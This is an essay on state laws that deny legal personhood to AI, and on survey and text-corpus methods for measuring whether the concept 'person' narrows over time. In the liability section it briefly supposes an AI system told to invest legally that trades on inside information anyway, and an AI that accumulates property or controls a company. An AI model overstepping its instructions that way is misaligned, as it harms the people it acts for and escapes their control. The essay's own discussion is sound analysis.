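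None of these laws fully settles the question. A later legislature can repeal a statute by an ordinary majority, even one that, like Utah's, forbids the legislature to grant personhood. State statutes also rank below the state and federal constitutions, which have their own clauses about persons. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings cases on behalf of animals, called Utah's law vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025). A trial court dismissed the suit in May 2025 because it found the dispute unsuitable for a court to decide, so the constitutional claims remain untested.

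### Keeping humans answerable

Supporters' best argument is that companies might otherwise blame their AI for harm. Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, worried that a company whose self-driving car caused a crash might blame the software. He told the news service Oklahoma Voice that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Public Radio Tulsa republished the Oklahoma Voice article as *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*.

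Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, explains how that could work. Corporate personhood usually shields a corporation's owners from its debts. Suppose a self-driving car injures a pedestrian whose care will cost $3 million. If the software were a legal person on the corporate model and its only asset were a $200,000 bond, she might recover no more than that. If the software is only a product, she can sue the company for the full amount, though she still has to show that the company is liable. Some scholars propose compulsory insurance, or letting victims reach the developer's assets when the developer has used the AI to commit fraud. Kalantry replies that developers might set aside too little, and that courts rarely let creditors collect from a corporation's owners.

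This is a good argument against copying the corporate model. It is weaker against personhood in general, because a legislature could make an AI system liable alongside its maker, so that the pedestrian could sue both.

There may also be cases in which no human is clearly at fault. The former federal judge Katherine Forrest told Kaste (2026), in *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI*, that there is "a hole in the law". In Kaste's example, somebody gives an AI system a bank account and tells it to invest legally, but it trades on inside information anyway. AI Frontiers cites Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could be useful, because the legal system could then hold them to account. A system that needs money or computing power to pursue its goals would have something to lose from a fine, whether or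 not it felt anything. AI Frontiers admits that it is unknown whether this would change how AI systems behave, and a system that can hold property can also accumulate it.

A ban on AI personhood does not by itself make anyone liable for a crash. Companies can't currently transfer their liability to an AI "person" because none exists, so the ban only prevents a future court from creating one. California addressed liability more directly by barring defendants in civil cases from arguing that their AI acted autonomously. The Kentucky proposal has a similar aim for crimes. For a legislator who cares mainly about accountability, such laws are more useful than a definition of "person".

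AI Frontiers points out that the enacted bans also don't address whether software, which they exclude from personhood, can run a corporation, which is a legal person. An AI system in control of a company could then use the company's property and contracts without any rights of its own. The sponsors of Tennessee's law cited companies that had appointed robots as chief executives (Tennessee House Republicans, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026). But Michele Reneau, who sponsored it in the House, says in *Machines are tools people are persons* that it does not change corporate law. Ohio's bill would close the gap by barring AI from serving as a corporate officer or manager.

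Supporters also want to protect people who use chatbots. Maynard mentioned users who try to marry AI companions and minors who harmed themselves after talking to a chatbot. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bills are unlikely to help, because a child can become just as attached to a chatbot after the state declares it a non-person. Rules about what companies may offer to children would address the danger directly, and Maynard has proposed a separate bill on that.

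Voting is a stronger reason for some kind of ban. If every running copy of an AI system had a vote, a company could outvote a town of 10,000 by starting 10,001 copies. AI Frontiers acknowledges this danger but would bar AI systems only from voting, leaving open whether they should have other rights.

### Religious reasons

Several sponsors give a religious reason that doesn't depend on consequences. Thaddeus Claggett, who introduced Ohio's bill, bases it on the doctrine that only humans bear the image of God, and he has said that a talking donkey would still not be human. In Tennessee, Senator Mark Pody wanted a line between man-made systems and "God-created life". Nichols told Kalantry that natural rights come from "the Creator—not algorithms".

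On this view a permanent ban makes sense, even though it ignores future discoveries. If a being matters because God made it in a particular way, no discovery about how well a machine reasons or whether it feels pain could change its status. Someone who wants the question left open has to argue against the doctrine itself, or against the state legislating on the basis of it.

The doctrine can't settle who should be a *legal* person, though, because corporations don't bear the image of God either, and the sponsors are content to let them remain legal persons. The sponsors could reply that a corporation is a group of human beings acting together, so its rights and duties ultimately belong to people who do bear that image. This distinguishes a corporation from an AI system with goals of its own. But a state may also make something a legal person simply because that is useful to humans, and the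 doctrine gives no reason to forbid this in every case.

### Legislating on a scientific question

The Regulatory Review observes that legislators often write scientific findings into law, for example when they define death or intoxication, and that this usually works because experts broadly agree. Experts disagree about whether AI could be conscious. Some think that a computer doing the right kind of processing would be, while others think that consciousness requires a living body. Legislators can decide how courts must treat AI systems, but their decision doesn't change whether those systems are conscious.

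According to The Regulatory Review, 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI systems would have some form of "inner experience" within ten years. That is far above the 2 per cent at which inclusion becomes the safer choice if wrongly excluding a being is 50 times as bad as wrongly including it. But their estimates were for AI systems having any inner experience at all, and the chance that a particular chatbot has it may be much lower. Studying AI also doesn't make the researchers experts on consciousness. The ratio of 50 is harder to defend here than for a hospital patient, because giving legal personhood to software that feels nothing could leave accident victims without compensation.

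The Regulatory Review's main complaint is that none of the laws provides for its own expiry or review. It suggests that Oklahoma could have added a clause ending the ban after ten years unless legislators renewed it. Another option is to require the legislature to review the ban if a body such as the National Academies reports that the science has materially changed. Britain did something comparable for animals by setting up a committee to advise Parliament as knowledge of their sentience develops.

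Legislatures can repeal these exclusions, as defenders can point out, but somebody has to want repeal enough to find a majority, and AI systems can't lobby or vote. A law that lapses puts the burden on those who want to keep the exclusion, much as the Privy Council did when it decided whether women could sit in the Canadian Senate. Where the burden falls probably matters more than the word "permanent" suggests, since many old statutes stay in place only because nobody gets round to removing them.

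A ten-year limit would also fit most of the supporters' arguments. If the danger is that companies will use AI personhood to avoid paying for accidents, legislators will know much more about that in 2036. Only supporters who share Claggett's reasoning have grounds to object to reconsidering the question then.

### The comparison with embryo laws

Idaho and Utah deny personhood to AI and also protect human embryos in terms that, according to Kalantry, suggest embryos are people. Idaho's definition of murder includes killing a human embryo or fetus. Utah's homicide law covers "an unborn child at any stage of its development". When Kalantry asked Walt Brooks, the sponsor of Utah's personhood law, about embryos, he said that "pre-birth entities are persons".

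Kalantry's first challenge concerns potential. Some people argue that embryos should be persons because they can become people, and some predict that AI will come to share human characteristics too. But an embryo that develops normally will remain the same individual when it one day thinks and talks. A chatbot released in 2026 will most likely never become conscious, and any later system that did would be its successor rather than the same individual. Someone can therefore accept the argument from potential for embryos and reject it for present chatbots. It would be harder to reject for a system that learned continuously and kept its identity over many years.

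Her second challenge is that legislators in both states seem to treat being genetically human as what makes something a person. This criterion includes embryos and excludes AI, but it cannot explain why corporations are legal persons. Brooks said that his bill "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it", although Utah recognises companies as legal persons and his bill did not change that.

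The legislators could repair this by acknowledging two routes to personhood. Human beings are persons because of what they are, and everything else is a person only if that serves some purpose. The legal scholar Jessica Berg has a similar theory, which Kalantry adopts. Berg also requires a natural person to have been born, and she lets nonhuman beings qualify through interests of their own, such as an interest in not suffering. The genetic test would then no longer settle whether AI can be a person. Legislators would have to explain why personhood for AI could never be useful and why its suffering, if it had any, would give it no claim to personhood. Kalantry concludes that AI should not be a legal person at present, because it has no such interests and because victims need a defendant with money, though both reasons could change.

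In these states, the words for protected human beings have come to cover earlier stages of life, while legislators have barred applying "person" to machines. Someone who compared only the number of recognised persons would see growth and overlook this exclusion.

### Feeling, moral powers and bundles of rights

If being human is not the test for personhood, another test has to replace it, and different tests would include different digital minds. One candidate is sentience, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad. This test would include a very simple system that could only suffer and exclude a highly intelligent one that felt nothing.

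*Artificial Persons* (2026) takes up a more demanding idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who described persons as having two moral powers. One is a capacity for a sense of justice, which lets someone understand and act on fair terms of cooperation. The other is a capacity to form, pursue and revise an idea of a good life. A machine might have both powers without feeling anything, if having them depends only on what it can do. Infants are a problem for this test, as they are for other capacity tests, because they don't yet have either power.

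Joel Leibo and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies confer to solve practical problems, rather than looking for a feature that makes something a person. They argue that societies can confer some of these rights and duties without the others. The law professor Lawrence Solum described one such partial bundle to Kaste. He said AI systems could be "limited-purpose legal persons" that sue, are sued, own shares and write cheques, but today's systems would not be subject to criminal charges, because they lack the capacities we associate with a moral being.

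A society that treated the rights and duties of personhood as separable could give an AI system a duty to pay damages without giving it a vote or a right to remain switched on. The danger is that humans might assign these rights and duties for their own convenience, giving a being that can suffer duties but none of the rights it needs.

It is unclear whether Utah's law would allow such a partial bundle of rights. The statute defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or some other person. If this means all of those rights and obligations together, Utah could still let an AI system own property, but if it means any of them, granting even one right would break the law. In the debate, Senator Michael Kennedy suggested that legislators could give the Great Salt Lake a right to "be functional" without making it a person, which depends on the first reading.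 North Dakota's original bill would have avoided this ambiguity by also banning "any right personhood entails".

### A brain replaced part by part

The criteria and the statutes conflict most clearly in a case that is not yet possible. A woman of 40 has a disease that destroys her neurons. Each year surgeons replace a tenth of her brain with electronic parts that send the same signals the lost cells would have sent. She goes on working, remembers her wedding and pays her mortgage. By the age of 50 she has no neurons left. Later her body fails, and doctors connect the electronic brain to an artificial body. Finally they transfer everything to a data centre, where she runs as software.

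| Stage | Sentience, if it needs living neurons | Two moral powers | Utah's law | Tennessee's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the brain replaced | Uncertain | Person | Person | Person |
| Whole brain replaced | Not a person | Person | Probably a person | Unclear |
| Artificial body | Not a person | Person | Not a person | Probably not a person |
| Software | Not a person | Person | Not a person | Not a person |

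If sentience depends only on what the parts of a brain do, she remains sentient to the end. If sentience requires living neurons, hers fades or stops at some point during the ten years of operations, and nobody could tell when, because she behaves the same throughout. The philosopher David Chalmers used a case like this to argue against the second view. On that view, halfway through she would insist that she sees a bright red while actually experiencing a dull one or almost nothing, and she would be wrong about her own mind even though her reasoning was sound. That is hard to believe but perhaps not impossible, since some people who go blind after brain damage insist that they can see.

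If the two moral powers are abilities, she keeps them throughout, because she can still deal fairly with others and change her plans. Leibo and colleagues' approach gives no single answer. Her bank would want her to stay liable for the mortgage at every stage. Her pension fund might ask whether she had died. Her fellow citizens might take away her vote once she became software, since somebody could copy her, but they could still forbid anyone to delete her.

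Under Utah's law, her personhood depends on whether she belongs to *Homo sapiens*. With an electronic brain in a living human body she probably does, although a court might have to decide whether she is alive, since American law generally counts people as dead once their whole brain has irreversibly stopped working. Once her body is artificial too, she has no living human cells and seems to be an "inanimate object" or an "artificial intelligence", a term the chapter doesn't define. Utah's homicide law protects an embryo a few days old, which also has no neurons.

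Tennessee's law excludes "any type of machine". Someone with a pacemaker contains a machine but isn't one, and the same is presumably true of a woman with half an electronic brain. It's hard to say how much more of her brain could be replaced before she counted as a machine. If the state also adopted a declaration like Missouri's and a court classed her as an AI system, the law would treat her as unable to be in pain, even if she said she was.

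Small differences in wording could decide her case. Idaho's law forbids *granting* personhood to an AI system, but she could argue that she has had it since birth, so nobody needs to grant it. That argument would fail in Utah, where a court also may not *recognise* personhood in an AI system.

For her, the exclusion would be narrowing in the full sense, since she was a person before the operation and would not be one after it. The sponsors had rivers, farm animals and chatbots in mind and almost certainly never thought about her. A judge who followed their expectations might well find that the law was not meant to exclude a woman whom everyone had known for 50 years, while one who applied the words as written would probably exclude her. Reading a text by its drafters' expectations kept people out in the disputes over "all men" and "persons", but here it could preserve her personhood.

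## Testing for narrowing with a fixed set of cases

Nobody asked Utah's legislators in 2024 whether a woman with an electronic brain would be a person, so a judge in 2060 would have to guess their answer. Researchers could avoid such guesswork by describing a set of beings to people now, asking whether each one is a person and what others owe it, and repeating the questions in the same words ten years later. If fewer people then say that a newborn is a person, a change in the description can't be the reason.

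This method is a proposal. Psychologists have tested its parts on other concepts or on moral concern in general, but no published study seems to have combined them to track the word "person" over time.

### Writing the cases

McGrath and Haslam (2020), in *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, did something similar for "bullying", "prejudice", "trauma" and "mental disorder". They wrote 66 stories of 30 to 50 words each. In one, a saleswoman's colleagues still play practical jokes on her after she has asked them to stop. Readers rated from 1 to 6 how far they agreed that this was an example of bullying. After a trial with 350 people, McGrath and Haslam kept the ten stories for each word that worked best statistically. People who accept more of the stories use the words more broadly.

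Researchers who study narrowing shouldn't select their cases in quite this way. A case that everyone agrees about looks useless because answers that don't vary can't correlate with anything. But everyone agrees that a healthy adult is a person, and it would matter a great deal if people began to disagree. The set therefore needs central cases as well as borderline ones.

Each case also has to state the relevant facts. If a case described only "an advanced AI system", one reader might imagine something that suffers and another a calculator. Each case has to list feeling separately from other abilities, because a being could have the two moral powers in *Artificial Persons* without feeling anything. The table shows the facts that a small set of cases might state.

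| Case | Feels pain | Plans its own future | Living human | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy teacher aged 35 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2026 |
| Newborn | Yes | No | Yes | 2026 |
| Permanently unconscious patient | No | No | Yes | 2026 |
| Chimpanzee | Yes | Yes | No | 2026 |
| AI system that keeps its promises | No | Yes | No | 2026 |
| Boulder | No | No | No | 2026 |
| Working copy of a human mind | Yes | Yes | No | When one seems possible |

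Readers may not believe a case's description of a being, so the researchers should ask them afterwards whether the being feels pain. They should report the answers of people who get this wrong separately instead of dropping them, because someone who can't accept that a machine feels pain, even in a story, may also deny it protection.

Because the cases state the facts, the test will miss any narrowing caused by changes in factual beliefs, as when people who eat beef come to think that cows suffer little. A second group of respondents could therefore read the same cases without the facts. Suppose 40 per cent of the first group call a chimpanzee a person in both years, while the figure in the second group falls from 40 to 25 per cent. Then people have probably changed their minds about what chimpanzees are like, but not about what makes something a person.

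*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) offers a model for the second group. Each participant saw 13 entities, drawn at random from 14 AI systems and 12 other entities such as animals, humans and objects. Participants were given a name, a picture and a two-sentence description of each entity, and judged how much of a mind it had and how much it mattered morally.

### Why one question is not enough

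"Is this a person?" tests how people use the word, and a second question is needed to test what follows from calling something a person. "What is owed to it?" is too vague to put to the public, so the researchers would ask about particular protections, such as whether a surgeon may kill this being to save five others or whether a laboratory may experiment on it.

If fewer people call newborns persons and fewer would protect them, the word has narrowed and newborns have lost protection as a result. If fewer people call them persons but everyone would protect them as before, only the word has changed, though newborns could still lose protection under any law that covers "persons". If people still call newborns persons but allow the experiments, protection has weakened.

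The best-developed survey in this area, the Moral Expansiveness Scale, covers only moral concern. Crimston, Bain and colleagues introduced it in *Moral expansiveness* (2016). Respondents place each of 30 entities, including family members, refugees, murderers, chickens and coral reefs, in one of four zones. Entities in the inner circle, who deserve the highest concern, score 3 and those outside the moral boundary score 0, so totals run from 0 to 90. In the first sample, 117 Americans averaged 44. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to different items are related and is at most 1, was 0.92.

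People with higher scores said they were more willing to donate a kidney, give money to environmental causes or die to save others. One of the six studies measured actual behaviour by giving 89 psychology students the chance to write in support of legal personhood for a chimpanzee called Tommy. Each extra point on the scale was associated with about 6 per cent higher odds of writing, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from roughly zero to 11 per cent. This is evidence that the scores predict behaviour, but it comes from one small group of students.

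Respondents may give a low score to something they consider a person. *Moral expansiveness short form* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) cut the scale to ten entities. On a scale from 0 to 3, respondents gave a murderer an average of 0.71 and an apple tree 1.08. Hardly any of them can have thought that the tree was a person and the murderer wasn't. Someone who feels no concern for a murderer may still insist that he get a fair trial.

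Totals can also hide a loss, just as a net count of persons can when some beings are added and others removed. In *The developmental origins of moral concern*, Neldner, Crimston and colleagues (2018) asked 151 children aged four to ten to place 24 pictures on a mat with three circles. Overall concern was about the same at every age, but older children cared more about sick children and trees and less about cats. A test for narrowing should therefore report each case separately.

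Crimston and colleagues wanted the short form to be less tied to politics, and its ten entities leave out refugees, terrorists and national leaders. That probably explains why its scores, unlike those on the full scale, were unrelated to political conservatism. But a test for narrowing needs to include groups that divide people politically, because they are among the most likely to lose protection.

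### Repeating the questions after years

The main papers on the Moral Expansiveness Scale contain no repeated measurements over years. The longest gap is five weeks, after which 307 people retook the short form. The correlation between their two scores was 0.61, which Crimston and colleagues call moderate. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't rule out narrowing. If everyone's score fell by ten points, their relative positions wouldn't change and the correlation would be 1, so researchers have to compare how high the scores were each time to detect a loss.

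Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2022), in *Moral Expansiveness Around the World*, gave the full scale to 6,665 people in 36 countries, but only once, in 2018 and 2019. Nearly all the variation in scores was between people in the same country, and differences between countries accounted for only about 4 per cent. A researcher who recruits different sorts of people for a second round could therefore easily mistake the difference between the two groups for a change in views over time.

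The 2016 studies show how large such a false change could be. Crimston and colleagues recruited the Americans for their first two studies through the same website, but the first group scored 44 on average and the second 54. With nearly 120 people in each group, chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. If the studies had been ten years apart, the difference would have looked like a large increase in moral concern.

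Sentience Institute's *AIMS survey 2024*, part of a series on American attitudes to AI that began in 2021, compared samples from two survey companies. People recruited through Prolific expressed less moral concern for AI than those recruited through the other company, even after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences. A series that switched to Prolific could therefore show a drop in concern even if nobody had changed their mind.

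The wording of the question has to stay the same too, since Laham found that asking whom to exclude produces larger circles than asking whom to include. The order of a comparison also matters. *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) cites a finding that people extend more concern when they compare animals with humans than when they compare humans with animals. Kirkland and colleagues suspect that a picture of circles makes people judge each entity relative to the others. Showing one case at a time, without circles, should reduce this.

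New kinds of being will appear between rounds. Researchers should add them to the set, record when each was added, and report their results separately. A single percentage for old and new cases together would make it hard to tell relative narrowing from a loss of old members. The new cases should also come after the old ones in the questionnaire, because starting with several questions about digital minds might change how people judge the newborn.

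### Locating the boundary

A simple model turns the percentages into an estimate of where people draw the line:

P(yes) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(x − b)))

Here P(yes) is the share of people who call a case a person, and x is how strongly the case shows the relevant features. The boundary, b, is the value of x at which half of the people say yes. The slope, a, is how sharply the answers change around b. If a is large, nearly everyone puts the boundary in the same place.

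Rearranging the formula gives b = x − ln(P/(1 − P))/a. Suppose a case is at x = 0.5 and the slope a is 2. If 60 per cent of people say yes, ln(0.6/0.4) is about 0.41 and b is about 0.5 − 0.41/2, or 0.30. If only 40 per cent say yes ten years later, the logarithm is about −0.41 and b is about 0.70. A being then has to show more of the features before half of people count it as a person.

The model also predicts what should happen to other cases if only the boundary has moved. In this example, the positions are invented, and zero on the scale marks a middling case.

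| Case | x | "Yes" when b = 0.30 | "Yes" when b = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy teacher | 3.0 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Borderline case A | 0.9 | 77% | 60% |
| Borderline case B | 0.5 | 60% | 40% |
| Borderline case C | 0.1 | 40% | 23% |
| Boulder | −3.0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

These predictions are useful because one case can't determine both a and b. For example, the 40 per cent for case B also fits a slope of 1 and a boundary of 0.91. If A and C fall as the table predicts, a general rise in the standard is a reasonable explanation. If only B falls, people have probably changed their minds about that particular kind of being.

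The sample has to be large enough to distinguish such falls from chance. If each round surveys a different group of 200 people, the margin of error on a change is about ten percentage points when the percentages are near 50. A fall from 60 to 40 per cent would therefore be clear, but a fall from 60 to 55 could be due to chance. Detecting the smaller fall would take at least 750 people in each round.

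The weak point of the model is x, the position of each case, because setting it means deciding how much feeling pain counts compared with planning a future or being human, which is the very thing people disagree about. Researchers could avoid that decision by estimating each position from the answers in the first round, but a position estimated in 2026 reflects the criteria people used in 2026. If people later care more about planning and less about species, the chimpanzee may rise while the newborn falls. No single movement of b can describe that change, because the order of the cases is different.

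### A changed attitude or a changed question

Suppose the share of people who call a newborn a person falls from 90 to 70 per cent. People may now think newborns matter less, or they may now use "person" to mean somebody with a legal identity.

Health researchers have a similar problem when they ask patients to rate their own lives before and after treatment, because what the ratings mean can change. They call this change a response shift. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* distinguishes three forms. In recalibration, people change their internal standard, so they might require more before saying "yes". In reprioritization, they change how much each component counts, as when planning comes to matter more than species. In reconceptualization, they redefine what they are rating. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change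 in self‐reported psychopathology* gives the example of patients who, before treatment, had never thought of bodily symptoms as part of depression.

Statisticians look for these shifts by testing measurement invariance, which means that the answers are related to the underlying attitude in the same way in both rounds. *Longitudinal Internal Validity of the Quality of Life after Brain Injury* describes a test in three steps, each of which adds a restriction to a statistical model of the answers:

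1. The same questions must belong together in both rounds. If they don't, people have redefined the concept.
2. Each question must be equally strongly related to the underlying attitude in both rounds. If this restriction makes the model fit worse, people have changed what they give weight to.
3. The level of the attitude at which people move from one answer to the next must stay the same. If this makes the fit worse, people have recalibrated.

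If the model passes all three, a difference in average scores reflects a difference in the attitude. *Resilience across time* shows the third step with a resilience questionnaire that French students answered twice. The researchers fitted one model in which the difficulty of each item could change between rounds and another in which it could not. In the first model, the lowest threshold of the first item went from −3.16 to −3.25, a change well within the margin of error.

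For "person", the comparison needs anchor cases, which the researchers assume people still judge as they did before. If the percentage who call the newborn a person falls while the percentages for the anchors stay the same, people haven't simply become stricter about saying yes. The teacher and the boulder are the safest anchors because nobody expects views about them to change, but the table above shows that their percentages hardly move even when the threshold for saying yes does. Detecting the teacher's change of half a percentage point would take more than 2,000 people in each round. A chimpanzee or an unconscious patient would be a more sensitive anchor, but views about them may really have changed.

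A shift that affects every case equally is even harder to interpret. *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change* explains that, when the model compares items, it defines recalibration relative to the other items that measure the same thing. If people became stricter about all the cases at once, no item would stay stable for comparison, and the model would probably classify the shift as a genuine change of attitude.

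McGrath and Haslam asked 17 yes-or-no questions about unrelated categories, such as whether yeast is an animal or chess is a sport. If people say yes less often to these too, they may have become stricter about categories in general. This is only a rough check, because people with broad categories had slightly broader concepts of harm in one of the studies (a correlation of 0.22) but slightly narrower ones in another (−0.12). Asking some respondents to explain in their own words why the newborn is or isn't a person would be more informative.

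Health researchers usually want to remove response shifts from their results, because a treatment is harder to judge when a patient redefines "depression". Somebody studying narrowing has to keep them, because if the public has redefined "person" as somebody with a legal identity, that redefinition may be the narrowing, and correcting for it would erase the finding. The questions about killing and experiments then show whether people would still protect the newborn.

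### When the first answers were wrong

The main objection to this test is that it measures change from a starting point that may have been wrong. If somebody had put a fixed set of cases to white landowners in Virginia in 1790, many would have denied that enslaved people had any claim to freedom. Later rounds would have recorded abolition as a departure from that baseline, and a researcher who treated every departure as an error would have classed abolition as an error.

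We can't answer this objection with the test alone. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* points out that engineers calibrate an instrument against a standard of known accuracy, but people who report on themselves have no external standard. Moral judgements don't have one either. The same limit applied to Curtis's use of past practice, which could show who had been a citizen but not who ought to be one. If we see a fall from 60 to 40 per cent, we know that people have changed their answers, but we still have to ask whether their reasons are good.

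The choice of starting year can determine whether the word seems to have narrowed. Suppose 40 per cent of people call a chimpanzee a person in 2026, 55 per cent in 2036 and 45 per cent in 2046. By 2046, the word has widened since 2026 but narrowed since 2036. Researchers should publish the whole series and record people's reasons in each round, so that readers can compare the arguments as well as the numbers. They should ask for an explanation of a rise as well as a fall, since either could be a mistake.

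The results also depend on whom researchers ask. Enslaved people in Virginia in 1790 would have given different answers from landowners, and a baseline that included them would have shown that the landowners' view was disputed. Researchers today can reduce this problem by sampling groups whose status others question, such as people with disabilities, and reporting their answers separately. They can't do this for newborns or chimpanzees, who can't answer the questions.

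A test that starts in 2026 also cannot show what people would have said in 1926. If "person" narrowed between those years, the baseline already includes the narrower use.

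## Testing for narrowing in large bodies of text

Researchers cannot survey the people of 1926, but they can compare how writers used a word in books, newspapers and court reports from different decades. Linguists already have programs that search millions of sentences for words whose use has changed. These programs track the sentences in which a word like "person" appears, but it is harder to infer from those sentences which beings the word covers.

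### Turning each use into a vector

The program first represents a word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Older methods gave a word one vector per period, based on the words that tended to appear near it. Giulianelli, Del Tredici and Fernández's *Analysing Lexical Semantic Change with Contextualised Word Representations* (2020) instead uses BERT, Google's 2018 language model, to compute a separate vector of 768 numbers for each use of a word, based on the passage around it. "Coach" then gets different vectors in a report about a football team and a story about horses.

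The distance between two uses, x and y, depends on the angle between their arrows:

d(x, y) = 1 − (x · y)/(|x||y|)

The distance between two uses of a word is 0 if their arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The average distance between all pairs of uses in one period measures the word's breadth. This average is low if nearly every sentence containing "person" is about who may vote, and higher if the sentences range from voting to surgery to dinner parties.

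Giulianelli and colleagues compared periods in three ways. Average pairwise distance (APD) pairs every use from one period with every use from the other. With N₁ uses in the first period and N₂ in the second, the formula is:

APD = (1/(N₁N₂)) Σᵢ Σⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ)

For the other two measures, the program sorts the vectors into groups of similar uses, or usage types. If pₖ is the share of uses that belong to type k, the entropy of the shares is:

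H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Entropy is 0 when all uses belong to one type and highest when every type is equally common. Dividing it by log₂ K, where K is the number of types, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the shares in one period, p, with those in another, q:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two periods have no usage types in common.

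Suppose that 40 per cent of the uses of "person" in the 1920s are about law, 30 per cent about medicine and 30 per cent about everyday life, and that in the 2020s the shares are 80, 15 and 5 per cent. For simplicity, let the distance between two uses be 0 if they are of the same type and 1 if they are of different types.

| Measure | 1920s (40/30/30) | 2020s (80/15/5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance within the period | 0.660 | 0.335 |
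| Entropy, in bits | 1.57 | 0.88 |
| Entropy on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.56 |

The average distance is the chance that two randomly chosen uses are of different types. For the 1920s, this is 1 − (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.66. Both breadth and entropy fall, which Giulianelli and colleagues would take as a sign of narrowing.

To calculate the divergence, we first average the two sets of shares, which gives 60, 22.5 and 17.5 per cent, with an entropy of 1.37 bits. We then subtract the average of the two original entropies, 1.57 and 0.88 bits, which leaves about 0.14 bits. The divergence would be the same if the shares had gone from 80/15/5 to 40/30/30, so it measures how much they changed but not whether the word narrowed or broadened.

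The direction of a change in entropy shows whether a word's uses have narrowed or broadened, but entropy may not change when one type of use is lost. If an equally common new type replaces the medical uses, entropy stays the same, whereas the divergence is 0.30.

Average pairwise distance can give a higher "change" score to a word that hasn't changed than to one that has, because the unchanged word's uses were always varied. Between the two periods in the table, the distance is 1 − (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05), or 0.62. A word that stayed at 40/30/30 for the whole century would score 0.66.

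### What the methods have found

Sagi, Kaufmann and Clark introduced an early version in 2009. They represented each use by the 15 words on either side of it and calculated the average cosine similarity of these contexts, which they called semantic density. Because density measures similarity instead of distance, it should rise when a word narrows; in the example above it would go from 0.34 to 0.665. *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change* (2018) treats rising density as a sign of broadening, which does not fit its own definition of density. Anyone who reuses a published density figure should check whether the source takes higher density to mean narrowing or broadening.

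Giulianelli and colleagues tested their measures on 99 words in the Corpus of Historical American English, a collection of fiction, newspapers and magazines. They computed about 1.3 million vectors for uses between 1910 and 2009. For "coach", entropy fell as one use, presumably for a vehicle, gradually died out with changes in technology. But entropy did not reveal a similar loss for "tenure". It rose because a new use appeared at the same time as people stopped using the word for the holding of land.

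They also compared their scores with five people's ratings of how much each word had changed between the 1960s and the 1990s. The correlations were between 0.276 and 0.285, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two older methods had reached 0.377 and 0.386 on essentially the same words. Correlations of this size are enough to pick out some promising words from a long list, but not to establish that a particular word has changed.

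Naomi Baes, Nick Haslam and Ekaterina Vylomova measured a term's breadth, sentiment and intensity in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*. They measured sentiment by averaging how pleasant people find the words within five places of the term. They measured intensity by averaging how agitated those words make people feel, and by counting how often an adjective such as "severe" came before the term. They used texts from psychology abstracts and general American sources, dated 1970 to 2016.

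In the psychology abstracts, "mental health" came to appear in more varied sentences, while in the general texts its sentences became more alike. So a word may broaden in one kind of text and narrow in another, even within one country. Baes and colleagues also tracked "perception" as a neutral comparison, and its sentences became more varied in both collections. Part of the change in "mental health" in psychology may therefore reflect a change in abstracts generally. A study of "person" would need several such comparison words.

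Since then, the methods have improved more at detecting that a meaning has changed than at describing how it changed. According to a 2024 survey by Camboim de Sá, Da Silveira and Pruski, revised in April 2026, the best current detectors use multilingual models further trained to tell word senses apart. One such model, XL-LEXEME, outperformed GPT-4 at judging whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. In a 2024 study, researchers used XL-LEXEME to match each use of a word to its dictionary senses and flag uses that fitted none of them. Someone looking for narrowing could instead list the dictionary senses that writers no longer use.

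It is unclear which method detects narrowing best. Camboim de Sá and colleagues found that most tasks have no agreed set of correct answers to test methods against, and that hardly anyone has yet used large generative models to describe kinds of change.

### False alarms

A word can begin to appear alongside different words without changing its meaning. Kutuzov and colleagues distinguish slow drifts in a word's core meaning from cultural shifts in its associations. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, for example, "sleep" came to appear more often with words for sleep disorders, though its meaning stayed the same.

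Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2022), in *Contextualized language models for semantic change detection*, scored how much 690 words had changed from each decade to the next between the 1960s and the 2000s. They then examined the highest scores, and none of the top ten reflected a clear case of a word gaining or losing a sense.

"Banish" came first because the collection included nearly all of a 1996 novel with a character called Banish, and the program had converted all text to lower case. "Indirectly" scored highly because of one long article about executives who held shares "directly and indirectly". The abbreviation "mg" changed because recipes began to list cholesterol. "Progressive" had such varied uses that it scored highly in every pair of decades, like the unchanged word in the example above. "Traditionally" changed its usual grammatical role. But "cell", which did gain the sense of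 a mobile phone, scored slightly below the average for all words.

"Person" could easily set off alarms like these. If a collection for the 1990s happened to include a few long insurance contracts, hundreds of uses of "insured person" would form a cluster of their own. If the next decade's collection had no contracts, the cluster would disappear and the word would seem to have narrowed.

Researchers can catch some false alarms by splitting the texts of a single decade at random and comparing the halves. If the halves differ as much as two decades do, the score doesn't show a change over time. Baes and colleagues similarly suggest shuffling the dates of all the texts and seeing how much change the program still finds. Neither check would expose the insurance contracts, because those do belong to one decade. Somebody has to read the sentences in the new cluster to find the contracts.

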